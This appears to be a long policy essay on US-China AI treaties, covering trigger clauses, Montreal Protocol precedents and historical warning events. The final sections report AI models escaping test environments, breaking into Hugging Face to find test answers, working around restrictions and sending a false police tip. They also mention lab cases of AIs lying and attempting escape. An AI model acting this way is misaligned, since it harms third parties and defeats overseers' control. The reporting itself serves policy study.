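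Abiri points out that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, and thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Officials can swap testing methods without a statute, and Bessent expected them to swap methods, but requiring developers to use those methods is a matter for domestic law.

Even the channel depends partly on domestic law, because Washington cannot warn Beijing about an incident that a company has kept to itself. A 2025 California law requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, generally within 15 days. The state senator Jerry McNerney told 玉渊谭天 that California could move first while the federal government was slow. But a 15-day deadline would be far too long for a hotline if an American model were already attacking a Chinese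 network.

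## Can a treaty be signed now and take effect only when danger appears?

A president who cannot get burdensome duties through the Senate might still win approval for a treaty that postpones them. A framework convention sets aims and institutions first and leaves those duties to later agreements, called protocols. A trigger clause puts the duties in the original treaty but suspends them until a defined event happens. Either design might suit a threat that few people yet take seriously. Governments have more experience with framework conventions, and their greatest success with one was protecting the ozone layer.

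### How the ozone treaties worked

In the mid-1970s the chemists Sherry Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would deplete the ozone layer over several decades if people kept using them. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, 28 countries agreed to share information about CFCs and to regulate them if the science clearly called for it. They also authorized the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to start negotiating a protocol. The convention set no limits on emissions. The United States ratified it in August 1986, according to a State Department memorandum, *Ratification of the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Levitsky, 1988).

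Two months after the Vienna meeting, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported a hole that opened in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. Governments therefore already had a forum and a mandate when this evidence arrived. (The foreword to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2018) wrongly puts the discovery before the convention.) But scientists had published warnings for a decade and some countries had already restricted CFCs on their own, so the case is less informative about threats that almost nobody has noticed.

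In September 1987, 46 countries signed the Montreal Protocol. It required members to hold their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998 (Official Journal of the European Communities, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1988). President Reagan (1987) sent the protocol to the Senate on 21 December, and senators approved it by 83 votes to 0 on 14 March 1988 (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*, 1988).

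The 50% cut would go ahead unless two-thirds of the members, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. Treaties usually fail when governments pay them little attention, but under this rule the cut would happen if governments did nothing.

Governments could also tighten the limits without asking their legislatures again. From 1990, experts had to review the science and available technology at least every four years. Members could vote for deeper cuts by a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of consumption, and the new limits would bind even members that had voted against them. In 1988, the senators had therefore agreed in advance to limits that nobody had yet proposed. Members first used this power in London on 29 June 1990, and the stricter limits took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol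 on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). An amendment published by UNEP replaced the consumption requirement with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest.

The protocol would also take effect only when at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it (Reagan's statement, Reagan Library, 1988), so a country that ratified early gave up nothing until most of the market had joined. Within a year of the protocol taking effect, members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members. Developing countries with low consumption could delay their cuts by ten years, and richer countries helped poorer ones to pay (Chemnick, 2022, *How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate*). Every country eventually ratified both ozone treaties, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by about the middle of the century.

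### What an AI treaty could copy

Senators could approve a cap on AI training once and let officials lower it later by a similar two-thirds vote of member countries. But in an agreement between only the United States and China, two-thirds would mean both countries, so either could veto a stricter limit.

The procedure also covers only what legislators have already agreed to regulate. When governments added hydrofluorocarbons, a family of chemicals used in air conditioners, the Senate had to vote again. It approved the change in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *US ratifies global phase-out of HFCs*. That was five votes more than needed. By analogy, officials might lower a cap on training computation on their own, but would need a new Senate vote to restrict research. Senators might also refuse to give officials this power, as McConnell did when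 he supported the climate convention.

Montreal's procedure would probably be too slow for AI as well. Members must receive a proposal six months before the vote, and a decision normally takes effect six months after official notice, so even a prompt change takes about a year. On the trend that Scher and colleagues use, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by two-thirds in that time.

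### Framework conventions that stay vague

The Montreal Protocol on ozone followed its parent convention unusually quickly. Villalobos and Maas (2024) note in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that it took effect only four months after the convention did. The first protocol to the UN biodiversity convention took effect ten years after its parent, and the first protocol to the climate convention took effect after eleven.

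The World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco convention, which took effect in February 2005, used vague terms for a different reason than the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention postponed precise duties until the science was firmer. Evidence that smoking kills was already available, and the tobacco convention's loose wording let countries with different policies join. It lists higher taxes and limits on duty-free sales as measures that governments' efforts to reduce demand "may include", and lets them choose others. A framework convention on AI would be more likely to follow the ozone path, with precise duties added later, if the obstacle were doubt about the danger. If governments accept the danger but give it low priority, as much of the polling suggests voters do, they could sign vague terms and leave them vague.

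Villalobos and Maas still think a framework convention may be the only workable kind of AI treaty. Governments do not yet know how capable AI systems will become or which responses will work. Multilateral treaties are hard to amend, so a detailed one might lock in the wrong rules for decades. A broad convention could also keep the world from splitting into an American-led group concerned with model safety and a Chinese-led group that wants a share of the benefits.

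They acknowledge that governments may treat minimum duties as sufficient, or ratify the convention and refuse its protocols. The treaty could then give an illusion of regulation and crowd out something better. The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, whom they cite, argues that needing a framework convention is a sign of political stalemate, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate too.

One proposal is a hybrid treaty, with firm duties where states already agree and general aims elsewhere. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, set detailed rules for transport and left liability to a later protocol. An AI convention could require governments to negotiate specific protocols by set deadlines and begin basic verification before any protocol is agreed. Members could reserve market access or some benefits of AI for countries that comply. A different proposal, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and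 colleagues, lists nine possible protocols and would prohibit development above an "unacceptable" level of risk until adequate controls exist.

How much a hybrid would achieve depends on how much states agree on. Villalobos and Maas pointed to UN resolutions and a growing view that some kinds of AI should be off limits. But the September 2026 agreement between the United States and China did not limit training, so the firm part of any hybrid they would both sign now would probably be small.

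The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, adopted a framework convention on AI in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), the Berlin think tank GPPi calls the convention a solid foundation despite its flaws and argues that its value will depend on ratifications beyond Europe. According to Villalobos and Maas, it makes exceptions for national security, defense and work done before a system is deployed. Those exceptions cover much of what an early agreement on transformative AI would have to control.

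### Why disagreement can help a trigger clause

People who disagree about whether danger is coming can agree on what to do if it comes. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that limits on AI would do a country 10 units of harm once they applied, and would prevent 40 units of harm if the trigger had been met. A skeptic puts the chance of the trigger being met at 2%, and a believer puts it at 60%.

| | Chance that the trigger is met | Expected gain if limits start now | Expected gain if limits wait for the trigger |
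|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 2% | 0.8 − 10 = −9.2 | 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 |
| Believer | 60% | 24 − 10 = +14 | 24 − 6 = +18 |

The skeptic would refuse immediate limits but accept the trigger clause, because its expected downside is only 0.2. Even a skeptic who thinks the trigger could only be a false alarm loses just 0.2, and a small trade concession could make up for that. The clause gives the believer strong protection only if it works, and the believer would prefer immediate limits if the chance of it working in time were below about 78%. If the Senate would never pass immediate limits, an unreliable trigger is still better for the believer than nothing.

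A trigger clause does less to win over legislators who believe in the danger but give it little weight. Suppose, as in the senator's arithmetic, that they count the full cost of 10 but only a tenth of the benefit of 40, or 4. They will vote no however likely they think the trigger is, because its probability multiplies the cost and the benefit equally. The clause overcomes low priority only if legislators also discount the cost because it is distant and uncertain. Many probably would, but an AI company that expected to meet the trigger within three years would have a strong reason to lobby against the treaty now.

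Somebody also has to monitor for the trigger, which costs money from the first day. If monitoring cost the skeptic 1, the gain of 0.6 would become a loss of 0.4. The clause therefore works only if monitoring is cheap or the package includes something else that skeptics want.

How the treaty defines its trigger also matters. If Trump means what he says about a hoax, he should expect that a trigger based on loss of control would never be met, and that one based only on AI capability would stop American companies just as they were winning.

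### A naval precedent

Naval treaties between the world wars also tied limits to events. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the size of warships and their guns, and after a minimum term any member could end it with two years' notice, as Japan eventually did. A later treaty, signed in London in the 1930s, had an "escalator clause" that let members exceed its limits if a country outside the treaty built larger ships, so members could accept limits without fearing that an outsider would outbuild them.

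The escalator clause loosened limits, so a navy that wanted bigger ships had a reason to announce that the condition was met. An AI trigger would tighten limits, which would give a government whose companies led in AI a reason to deny that the condition was met. The naval precedent therefore supports conditional duties in general, but it is better evidence for a clause that releases members from a cap when a non-member races ahead.

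### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In a November 2024 TIME article, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a treaty whose restrictions would tighten when a trigger was met. Members, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came "too close to loss of control". The proposal builds on "if-then commitments", in which a developer or government promises in advance to act if a system shows a specified dangerous ability. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists had recommended such commitments in the journal Science.

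National AI safety institutes would decide how close is too close. Companies could still build more general systems if they showed that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, a figure the proposal borrows from nuclear reactors. The proposal would not restrict narrow systems, such as those for climate modeling or drug discovery. In 2025 the South China Morning Post article *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* presented this design as a way to handle uncertainty over timing, since some executives expected AGI within two or three years and skeptics thought it could take a decade.

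In 2025, Scholefield and colleagues described how such a treaty could work. Once a training run passed a computation threshold, institutes would test the model at intervals during its development. They could examine its inner workings as well as its answers, and could ask the developer for a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. If they found the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to ensure that development paused. Accredited auditors would also check the company's security and risk management, and cloud providers would report how much computation their customers used. The pause is conditional, but the audits and reporting would begin when the treaty did, so a skeptic would have to accept those burdens as well as the possibility of a pause.

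The same proposal was posted on an internet forum as *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, where readers asked how members would verify compliance and whether the treaty amounted to a "race to the brink" in the hope of being able to stop there. The 2025 paper answers much of the question about verification, with methods similar to those in the MIRI draft. The objection about racing is harder to meet, because companies would keep their momentum, staff and hardware until they had to stop.

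### Limits first, conditions later

Finke (July 2026) takes the opposite approach in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, arguing that governments should cap training computation immediately and decide later when to relax the cap. Scher and colleagues also propose an immediate cap. Finke argues that the ozone model delays too much, because ozone loss was slow and roughly linear while AI advances quickly and exponentially.

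Finke reviewed earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found that none defined when the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set rules for members that wanted to leave early. Finke judges possible conditions for ending a treaty by whether they track the real risk, whether everyone can verify them, how much freedom they leave to governments, and whether they have worked before. Conditions that track the risk well tend to be hard to verify. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but has nothing to do with safety, whereas progress in safety research matters a great deal but is hard to measure.

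The paper therefore recommends a five-year agreement and a new organization that would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest frontier data center so far took to build. This would give members some time to respond if an outsider started to catch up.

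This design does little to win over a skeptical legislature, since its burdens begin at once. A five-year term might persuade a few legislators who could accept a temporary cap but not an indefinite one. However, companies could plan larger training runs for when the term ends. If governments could not agree on an extension, the limits would presumably lapse. The Montreal Protocol's rule on the 50% cut was safer because the cut went ahead if members failed to agree.

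### Where triggers fail

An inspector cannot measure whether an AI system is "too close to loss of control" or whether it carries a risk of 0.002% a year. Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident from the failure rates of its parts, but nobody has comparable figures for an AI system escaping control. Britain's AI institute said in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe. Small changes in the wording of a question can also change a model's test score.

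Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, suggests first identifying a result that would convince policymakers, then designing a test that could produce it. For example, a randomized trial could measure whether AI helps people without expertise make a biological weapon. Governments could write such a result into a treaty. Others would require developers to prove safety, with a pause if doubt remained. This removes the need to prove danger, but researchers do not yet know what would count as adequate proof of safety.

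Tests also become less useful once models answer nearly every question correctly, because the score no longer distinguishes a capable system from a dangerous one. Governments must then either stop all of these models or ignore their own trigger. A threshold set in computation also becomes less accurate as training methods improve. Proposals range from annual review to revision every couple of months. On the threefold yearly trend, the threshold would be off by a factor of only about 1.2 after two months. Frequent revision is practical only if governments let experts make the changes without ratification.

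Companies have reasons to pass a test without becoming safer. Finke describes testers who spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system. None of them succeeded on all ten test questions, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Opponents of AI could also manipulate a condition, for example by deliberately causing an incident if governments had tied limits to incidents.

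A trigger based on released products would come too late, since dangerous abilities will probably appear first in models that a company uses internally. Tests during training would help only if institutes knew which training runs to test. Reports from cloud providers would not cover a company that trained in its own data center, so governments would also have to track chips and power use.

The institutes are public bodies, which makes them more independent of AI companies but less independent of their governments. Because of secrecy, an institute might only be able to run the most sensitive tests on models developed in its own country. The American institute would then decide whether American companies had to pause, under pressure from a White House that did not want to lose to China. As of early 2025, China had no official institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese bodies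 that did similar work. Institutes could agree to recognize each other's findings, but that requires trust. A default like Montreal's might protect them better. If an adverse finding automatically triggered a pause that lasted until both governments voted to lift it, pressure on one institute's later judgment would achieve less.

A government could also refuse to pause after everyone agreed that the condition had been met. A skeptical government signs because the duties seem unlikely to apply, and may no longer want to be bound when they do, like the leading country in the earlier example that came to expect AGI. Its leaders might accept the pause if the trigger convinced them that the danger was real, but if it only convinced them that they were winning, they would look for a way to avoid pausing.

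Existing treaties often give members a legal way to withdraw. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause that allowed withdrawal when "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many members still reject its right to do so. Finke would omit such a clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, but this would not physically stop a government determined to continue. The most direct remedy the paper mentions is hardware that would give members keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that each could halt the others' development by withholding its key. Finke hopes governments will build something like this but assumes they will not have it. Their main reason to comply would then be the damage to their reputations if they broke their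 word.

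## Which alarming events have led to international agreements?

Even without a trigger clause, governments might act after an accident or a frightening demonstration. Many people who work on AI governance hope that a "warning shot" or "warning event", which reveals a danger before the worst harm occurs, would persuade governments to sign a treaty they would have refused earlier. Some past events led to treaties, but the treaties that came quickly required little of the countries that signed them.

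### How an event changes policy

The standard account comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. It builds on an older theory of organizations in which problems, solutions and decision-makers exist independently and combine unpredictably, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). Kingdon described three streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a situation as a problem they must address, often because of a major event. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, sometimes years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of the public mood, changes of government and pressure from organized groups. Major change becomes possible when the three come together in a policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as often fleeting.

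An alarming event mainly affects the problem stream by drawing attention to a problem. Most windows for policy change close unused. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that attention often jumps to another problem before anyone can develop a solution from scratch, so specialists may have to prepare solutions in advance.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events". He defines these as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or suggest that greater harm is possible, and that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. Their effects depended heavily on who was ready to use them. An organized community of scientists and engineers could press for particular measures after earthquakes, while the community concerned with hurricanes was weaker.

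Kingdon was writing about Washington. A treaty needs windows to open in at least two capitals at once, for the same text.

In the earlier calculation of a senator's vote, an event can raise either the weight the senator gives the issue (s) or the senator's estimate of the chance of disaster (p). Suppose the 67th senator puts that chance at 20% and therefore votes yes only if s is above 0.2. Normally s is 0.165. An event lifts it to 0.8, after which it halves every six months. The senator would vote yes for one year, so a treaty that took two years to negotiate would arrive too late. But if the event also raised p to 25% and that belief lasted, the senator would still vote yes after s returned to 0.165. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a slow treaty needs an event that changes senators' estimates of the risk and not only the weight they give the issue.

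### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They agreed on the Washington-Moscow hotline eight months later, and on a partial ban on nuclear tests a month after that.

Before the crisis, both governments had proposed better communication between leaders, the Americans in April 1962 and the Soviets in July, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. But each had included the idea in a much larger disarmament plan, and the Soviets would not separate it from theirs. On 12 December the United States proposed a communications link as a separate measure. The two countries signed the agreement on 20 June 1963.

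The American paper said it was neither necessary nor desirable to specify every situation in which leaders might use the link. That was sensible for a hotline, because either leader could send a message whenever he wanted. Leaving the situations unspecified would not be enough for the new US-China channel, which depends on governments reporting their own incidents.

The Cuban Missile Crisis played a smaller part in the 1963 test ban, because negotiations had begun in May 1955, the year after an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. By 1958 the public in many countries feared radioactive fallout, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing while they negotiated.

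The main obstacle to a comprehensive test ban was inspection. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the dispute through declassified American documents. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By the end of 1962 the Soviets were hinting at two or three visits a year. The Kennedy administration had treated eight to ten as sufficient, and Kennedy was willing to consider five. Even after the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments could not resolve a difference of two or three visits. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was.

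The solution was to exempt underground tests from the ban, since outsiders could detect the other kinds without entering the country. The United States had suggested this limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev rejected it until late spring 1963. The leaders' private letters and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June then improved relations. Talks began in Moscow on 15 July and produced a treaty in ten days, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Governments signed it on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

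The Cuban Missile Crisis probably helped bring about the nuclear test ban. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says that Kennedy and Khrushchev reopened their discussion of a ban because of the crisis. Glenn Seaborg, who ran the US Atomic Energy Commission, recalled that it left Kennedy more devoted to arms control than any president he had known, according to the Nuclear Museum. But the two leaders also had a common rival in China. Kennedy wanted a ban partly to hinder China's nuclear program, and his negotiator thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate Beijing.

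The treaty also restricted the superpowers less than its name suggests. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, argued that the United States could keep its nuclear superiority only by testing in every environment. They later accepted the treaty on conditions that included continued testing. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine, and the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* notes that those tests continued for three more decades. The treaty did end the superpowers' atmospheric tests, whose fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

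This is a discouraging precedent for a cap on AI training, because a cap like MIRI's would need inspections and the missile crisis did not lead to them. A limit that left companies another way to continue might pass more easily, but it would also leave much of the danger in place.

### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. No treaty required the Soviet government to warn neighboring countries, and it admitted the accident only under pressure.

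The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power, responded quickly to the Chernobyl explosion. Its board decided on 21 May 1986 to have treaties drafted. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to strengthen international co-operation in nuclear safety and radiological protection* (1986). Governments adopted two conventions on 26 September, five months after the explosion. One requires a country to give notice of an accident that might spread radiation across borders. The other sets up a system for sending help, under which governments tell the IAEA what experts and equipment they could provide.

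Chernobyl persuaded governments to turn existing voluntary guidelines into binding agreements. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* describes guidelines on emergency assistance from 1984 and on reporting accidents from 1985. The International Atomic Energy Agency had circulated model assistance agreements as early as 1967.

According to the IAEA's record of the September session, Hungary's delegate called the conventions "merely the first step". Rules on how safely countries must run their reactors came eight years later, in the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety. According to its preamble, reproduced in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), the convention commits governments to basic principles rather than "detailed safety standards".

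Two other reactor accidents led to no new treaty. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released little radiation, and the United States responded through its own regulator. The Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments adopted only a non-binding action plan. The treaties on notification and assistance already existed by then, so there were fewer gaps for a new treaty to fill.

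Three Mile Island helped prepare the response to Chernobyl. After the accident, the American nuclear industry created a body through which plants inspected one another, and operators worldwide copied it after 1986. A smaller event can add to the available policy options even when it leads to no international agreement.

### COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency in January 2020. In December 2021 its members agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and they adopted one on 20 May 2025, more than five years after the declaration. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) reports that 124 countries had voted for it the day before, with none against and 11 abstaining. The United States did not take part. The treaty's text gives the WHO no authority over national laws and no power to order lockdowns or vaccination.

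Governments still cannot sign the WHO pandemic agreement. They won the 2025 vote by leaving the hardest subject to an annex, and the agreement opens for signature only once they adopt that annex. It then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Under the annex, countries would share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens and get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) describes the dispute (its headline is wrong about the signing). Poorer countries remember waiting for vaccines and want companies to accept binding terms before they see the data. Richer countries have agreed that 20% of vaccines made in an emergency should go to the WHO, but they think binding terms would slow research.

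In May 2026, WHO members gave themselves another year to finish the annex (Buder, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, 2026). That September, one of the agreement's architects warned against delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). After two weeks of talks in November, a Brazilian ambassador reported considerable progress on both pathogen access and benefit sharing (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The members now aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). If they succeed, the first signature will come more than seven years after the emergency began.

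COVID-19 killed millions of people and dominated politics everywhere, so low salience cannot explain the slow start on a pandemic agreement. Governments disagreed about who would give up what. The much smaller SARS outbreak of 2003 led WHO members to adopt, within two years, binding rules that widened governments' duty to report outbreaks.

### Sputnik and other events that fed a race

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody, but a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to America. Within a year the United States had launched its own satellite, founded the military research agency now called DARPA, created NASA and passed a law to fund science education. In 1960 Kennedy campaigned on the claim that the United States was on the wrong side of a "missile gap", but it turned out to have more missiles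 than the Soviet Union.

The Soviets had been calling for a nuclear test ban since 1955, and Sputnik slightly helped that cause. Eisenhower responded to the shock by giving scientists a larger role in the White House, and Burr and Montford show that these scientists became advocates of a ban. In March 1958, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that the United States should be ahead in nearly all weight classes of nuclear weapon by the end of the year, so a ban would preserve an American advantage. Sputnik also led to funding for an arms race, and that funding came much faster than the argument for a ban.

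The Cuban Missile Crisis showed the American and Soviet leaders that they could both die. Sputnik also frightened Americans, but because it suggested that the Soviet Union might be winning, and the natural response was to catch up.

Other events during the test ban negotiations also pushed governments apart. In the spring of 1960 the negotiators had only two large issues left, the number of inspections and the length of a pause on small underground tests. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended hopes of settling both issues at a summit that month. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviets broke the testing moratorium. The United States resumed testing two weeks later, and together the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

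### Small duties come quickly

| Event | What governments agreed | What it required | Time after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | Nothing | – | – |
| Missile crisis, 1962 | Hotline, June 1963 | Install and staff a communications link | 8 months |
| Missile crisis, 1962 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | Move nuclear tests underground | 9 months, after 8 years of effort |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Notification and assistance conventions, September 1986 | Report accidents, list available help | 5 months |
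| Chernobyl, 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | Apply basic safety principles | 8 years |
| SARS, 2003 | Revised health regulations, 2005 | Report outbreaks | 2 years |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, 2025, not yet open for signature | Share pathogen data and vaccines | More than 5 years |

States agreed to duties to communicate between five months and two years after the alarming event. Only the Partial Test Ban Treaty limited something powerful states wanted to do, and they agreed to it quickly because they could continue testing nuclear weapons underground. The ozone treaties are the best counterexample, because governments agreed to real cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals two years after scientists reported the ozone hole, though they had laid the groundwork before the report.

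An AI agreement might follow the same pattern. After an alarming event, governments could probably turn the vague incident channel between Washington and Beijing into firm reporting rules within a year. The historical cases give much less reason to expect a cap on training.

### Do the proposed conditions hold?

Recent writing on AI warning events lists five conditions that make an agreement more likely: a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, an existing institution with the necessary expertise and standing, aligned interests among the main governments, and a ready solution. Chernobyl meets all five, as expected, because the list is partly based on it.

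Cross-border harm, a clear cause and an existing institution each look less important when compared across cases. Cross-border harm can't be necessary, since the missile crisis led to agreements without any. COVID-19 caused plenty of it, yet governments still struggled to agree. A clear cause may help, and governments did quarrel over whether that virus came from an animal or a laboratory, but by 2026 the dispute holding up the annex was about vaccines. The IAEA's speed after Chernobyl is good evidence that an existing institution helps, because a Cold War rival could hardly have convened the Soviets. But the WHO existed before COVID-19, and it could convene governments without being able to make them agree.

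Aligned interests are the hardest condition to test. If analysts infer alignment from the fact that governments signed, the condition explains nothing. They need earlier evidence, such as what each side had already offered. By that test, the superpowers' interests were aligned on a hotline by July 1962, three months before the Cuban Missile Crisis, but not on inspections.

Of the conditions considered, having a solution ready best fits the cases. Officials had written down the core of the hotline, the test ban and the Chernobyl conventions before the events credited with producing them. This is consistent with what Cairney and Zahariadis say about preparing solutions early. But a ready solution is not sufficient, because Sputnik did not lead to a test ban even though a proposal for one was ready.

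Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, but the usual discussion covers only about five cases, so nearly any pattern would fit them. Analysts also tend to choose famous cases, and some events are famous partly because a treaty followed. A better method would be to take every event of a certain kind and count how many led to an agreement. The WHO declared eight international health emergencies between 2009 and 2024, including Zika, two Ebola outbreaks and mpox twice. Only COVID-19 led governments to negotiate a new treaty. One in eight is a rough figure from a single field, but it is a better starting point for a forecast than a famous case such as Chernobyl.

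The list also leaves out how much an agreement demands of the governments that sign it, which separates the fast agreements from the slow ones at least as well as any of the five conditions. The two governments could have a clear cause, a trusted institution and a finished draft of a training cap, and both could still refuse to accept the inspectors.

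## Have AI incidents been clear enough to move governments?

People who study AI risk disagree about whether AI will cause an event like Chernobyl, frightening enough to move governments but limited enough to survive. Those who expect one argue that if AI systems improve gradually, some system should try to escape its developer's control before any system is able to escape permanently. The early attempts would fail or do limited harm, and investigators could study the records in time for governments to act.

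Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI doubt that an AI accident will give governments a clear warning. They argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. They also argue that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make clumsy mistakes that gave people time to respond. Any accident people survive will therefore come from a weaker system, and people can dispute its lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could say they needed to build better AI to defend against pandemics.

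Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to get used to small failures. They recall that around 2010, some people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Researchers have since seen both in laboratory settings, and the response was "a collective shrug". People could dismiss the results because the AIs misbehaved in only a small fraction of runs, in contrived tests, and may only have been playing a role. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if a later model tries a little harder to escape, people will already be used to such behavior.

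This argument shows that a survivable accident can't prove much about superintelligence, but governments have acted on much less than proof. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves give the example of the United States, which overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq after the September 11 attacks because some officials already wanted to. They conclude that a warning will help only if people in government have prepared for it. The historical cases support this, since a ready solution was the condition that fitted them best.

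### What a usable warning would look like

Safety researchers have proposed tests for whether an event would work as a warning. The event has to come early enough, and people have to feel its effects and be able to tell that AI caused it. It must also surprise them, because an event they fully expected gives them no reason to change their minds. And it has to make them want restraint, since some frightening events make people want more of the technology instead.

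A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be visible and sudden, but it might be hard to attribute to AI and might not turn governments against the technology. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and it would be harder still to show that a chatbot had helped to design a virus. The AI company would need to have kept the conversation and be willing to hand it over. Governments would also want AI to help them develop vaccines. A military success with AI would be easier to attribute, but generals would respond by asking for more AI, much as Sputnik led to spending on rockets.

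Cyberattacks are easier to attribute because they often leave records. Whether people notice them depends on what stops working. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, caused shortages and panic buying without damaging any equipment. A more sophisticated attack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, but few people outside the security profession remember it.

Investigators can also take too long to trace an incident to AI. Suppose an AI system running intensive care machines decided to let patients die. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have lost interest. Some campaigners therefore want to teach people in advance what such an event would mean.

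### The incidents of July to October 2026

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called it a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

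Reports of other incidents soon followed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite Anthropic's 30 July disclosure of three incidents in its cybersecurity tests, a 4 August report from Britain's AI Security Institute, and a 6 August WIRED article saying that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had also escaped containment.

In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one July case, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting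 and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

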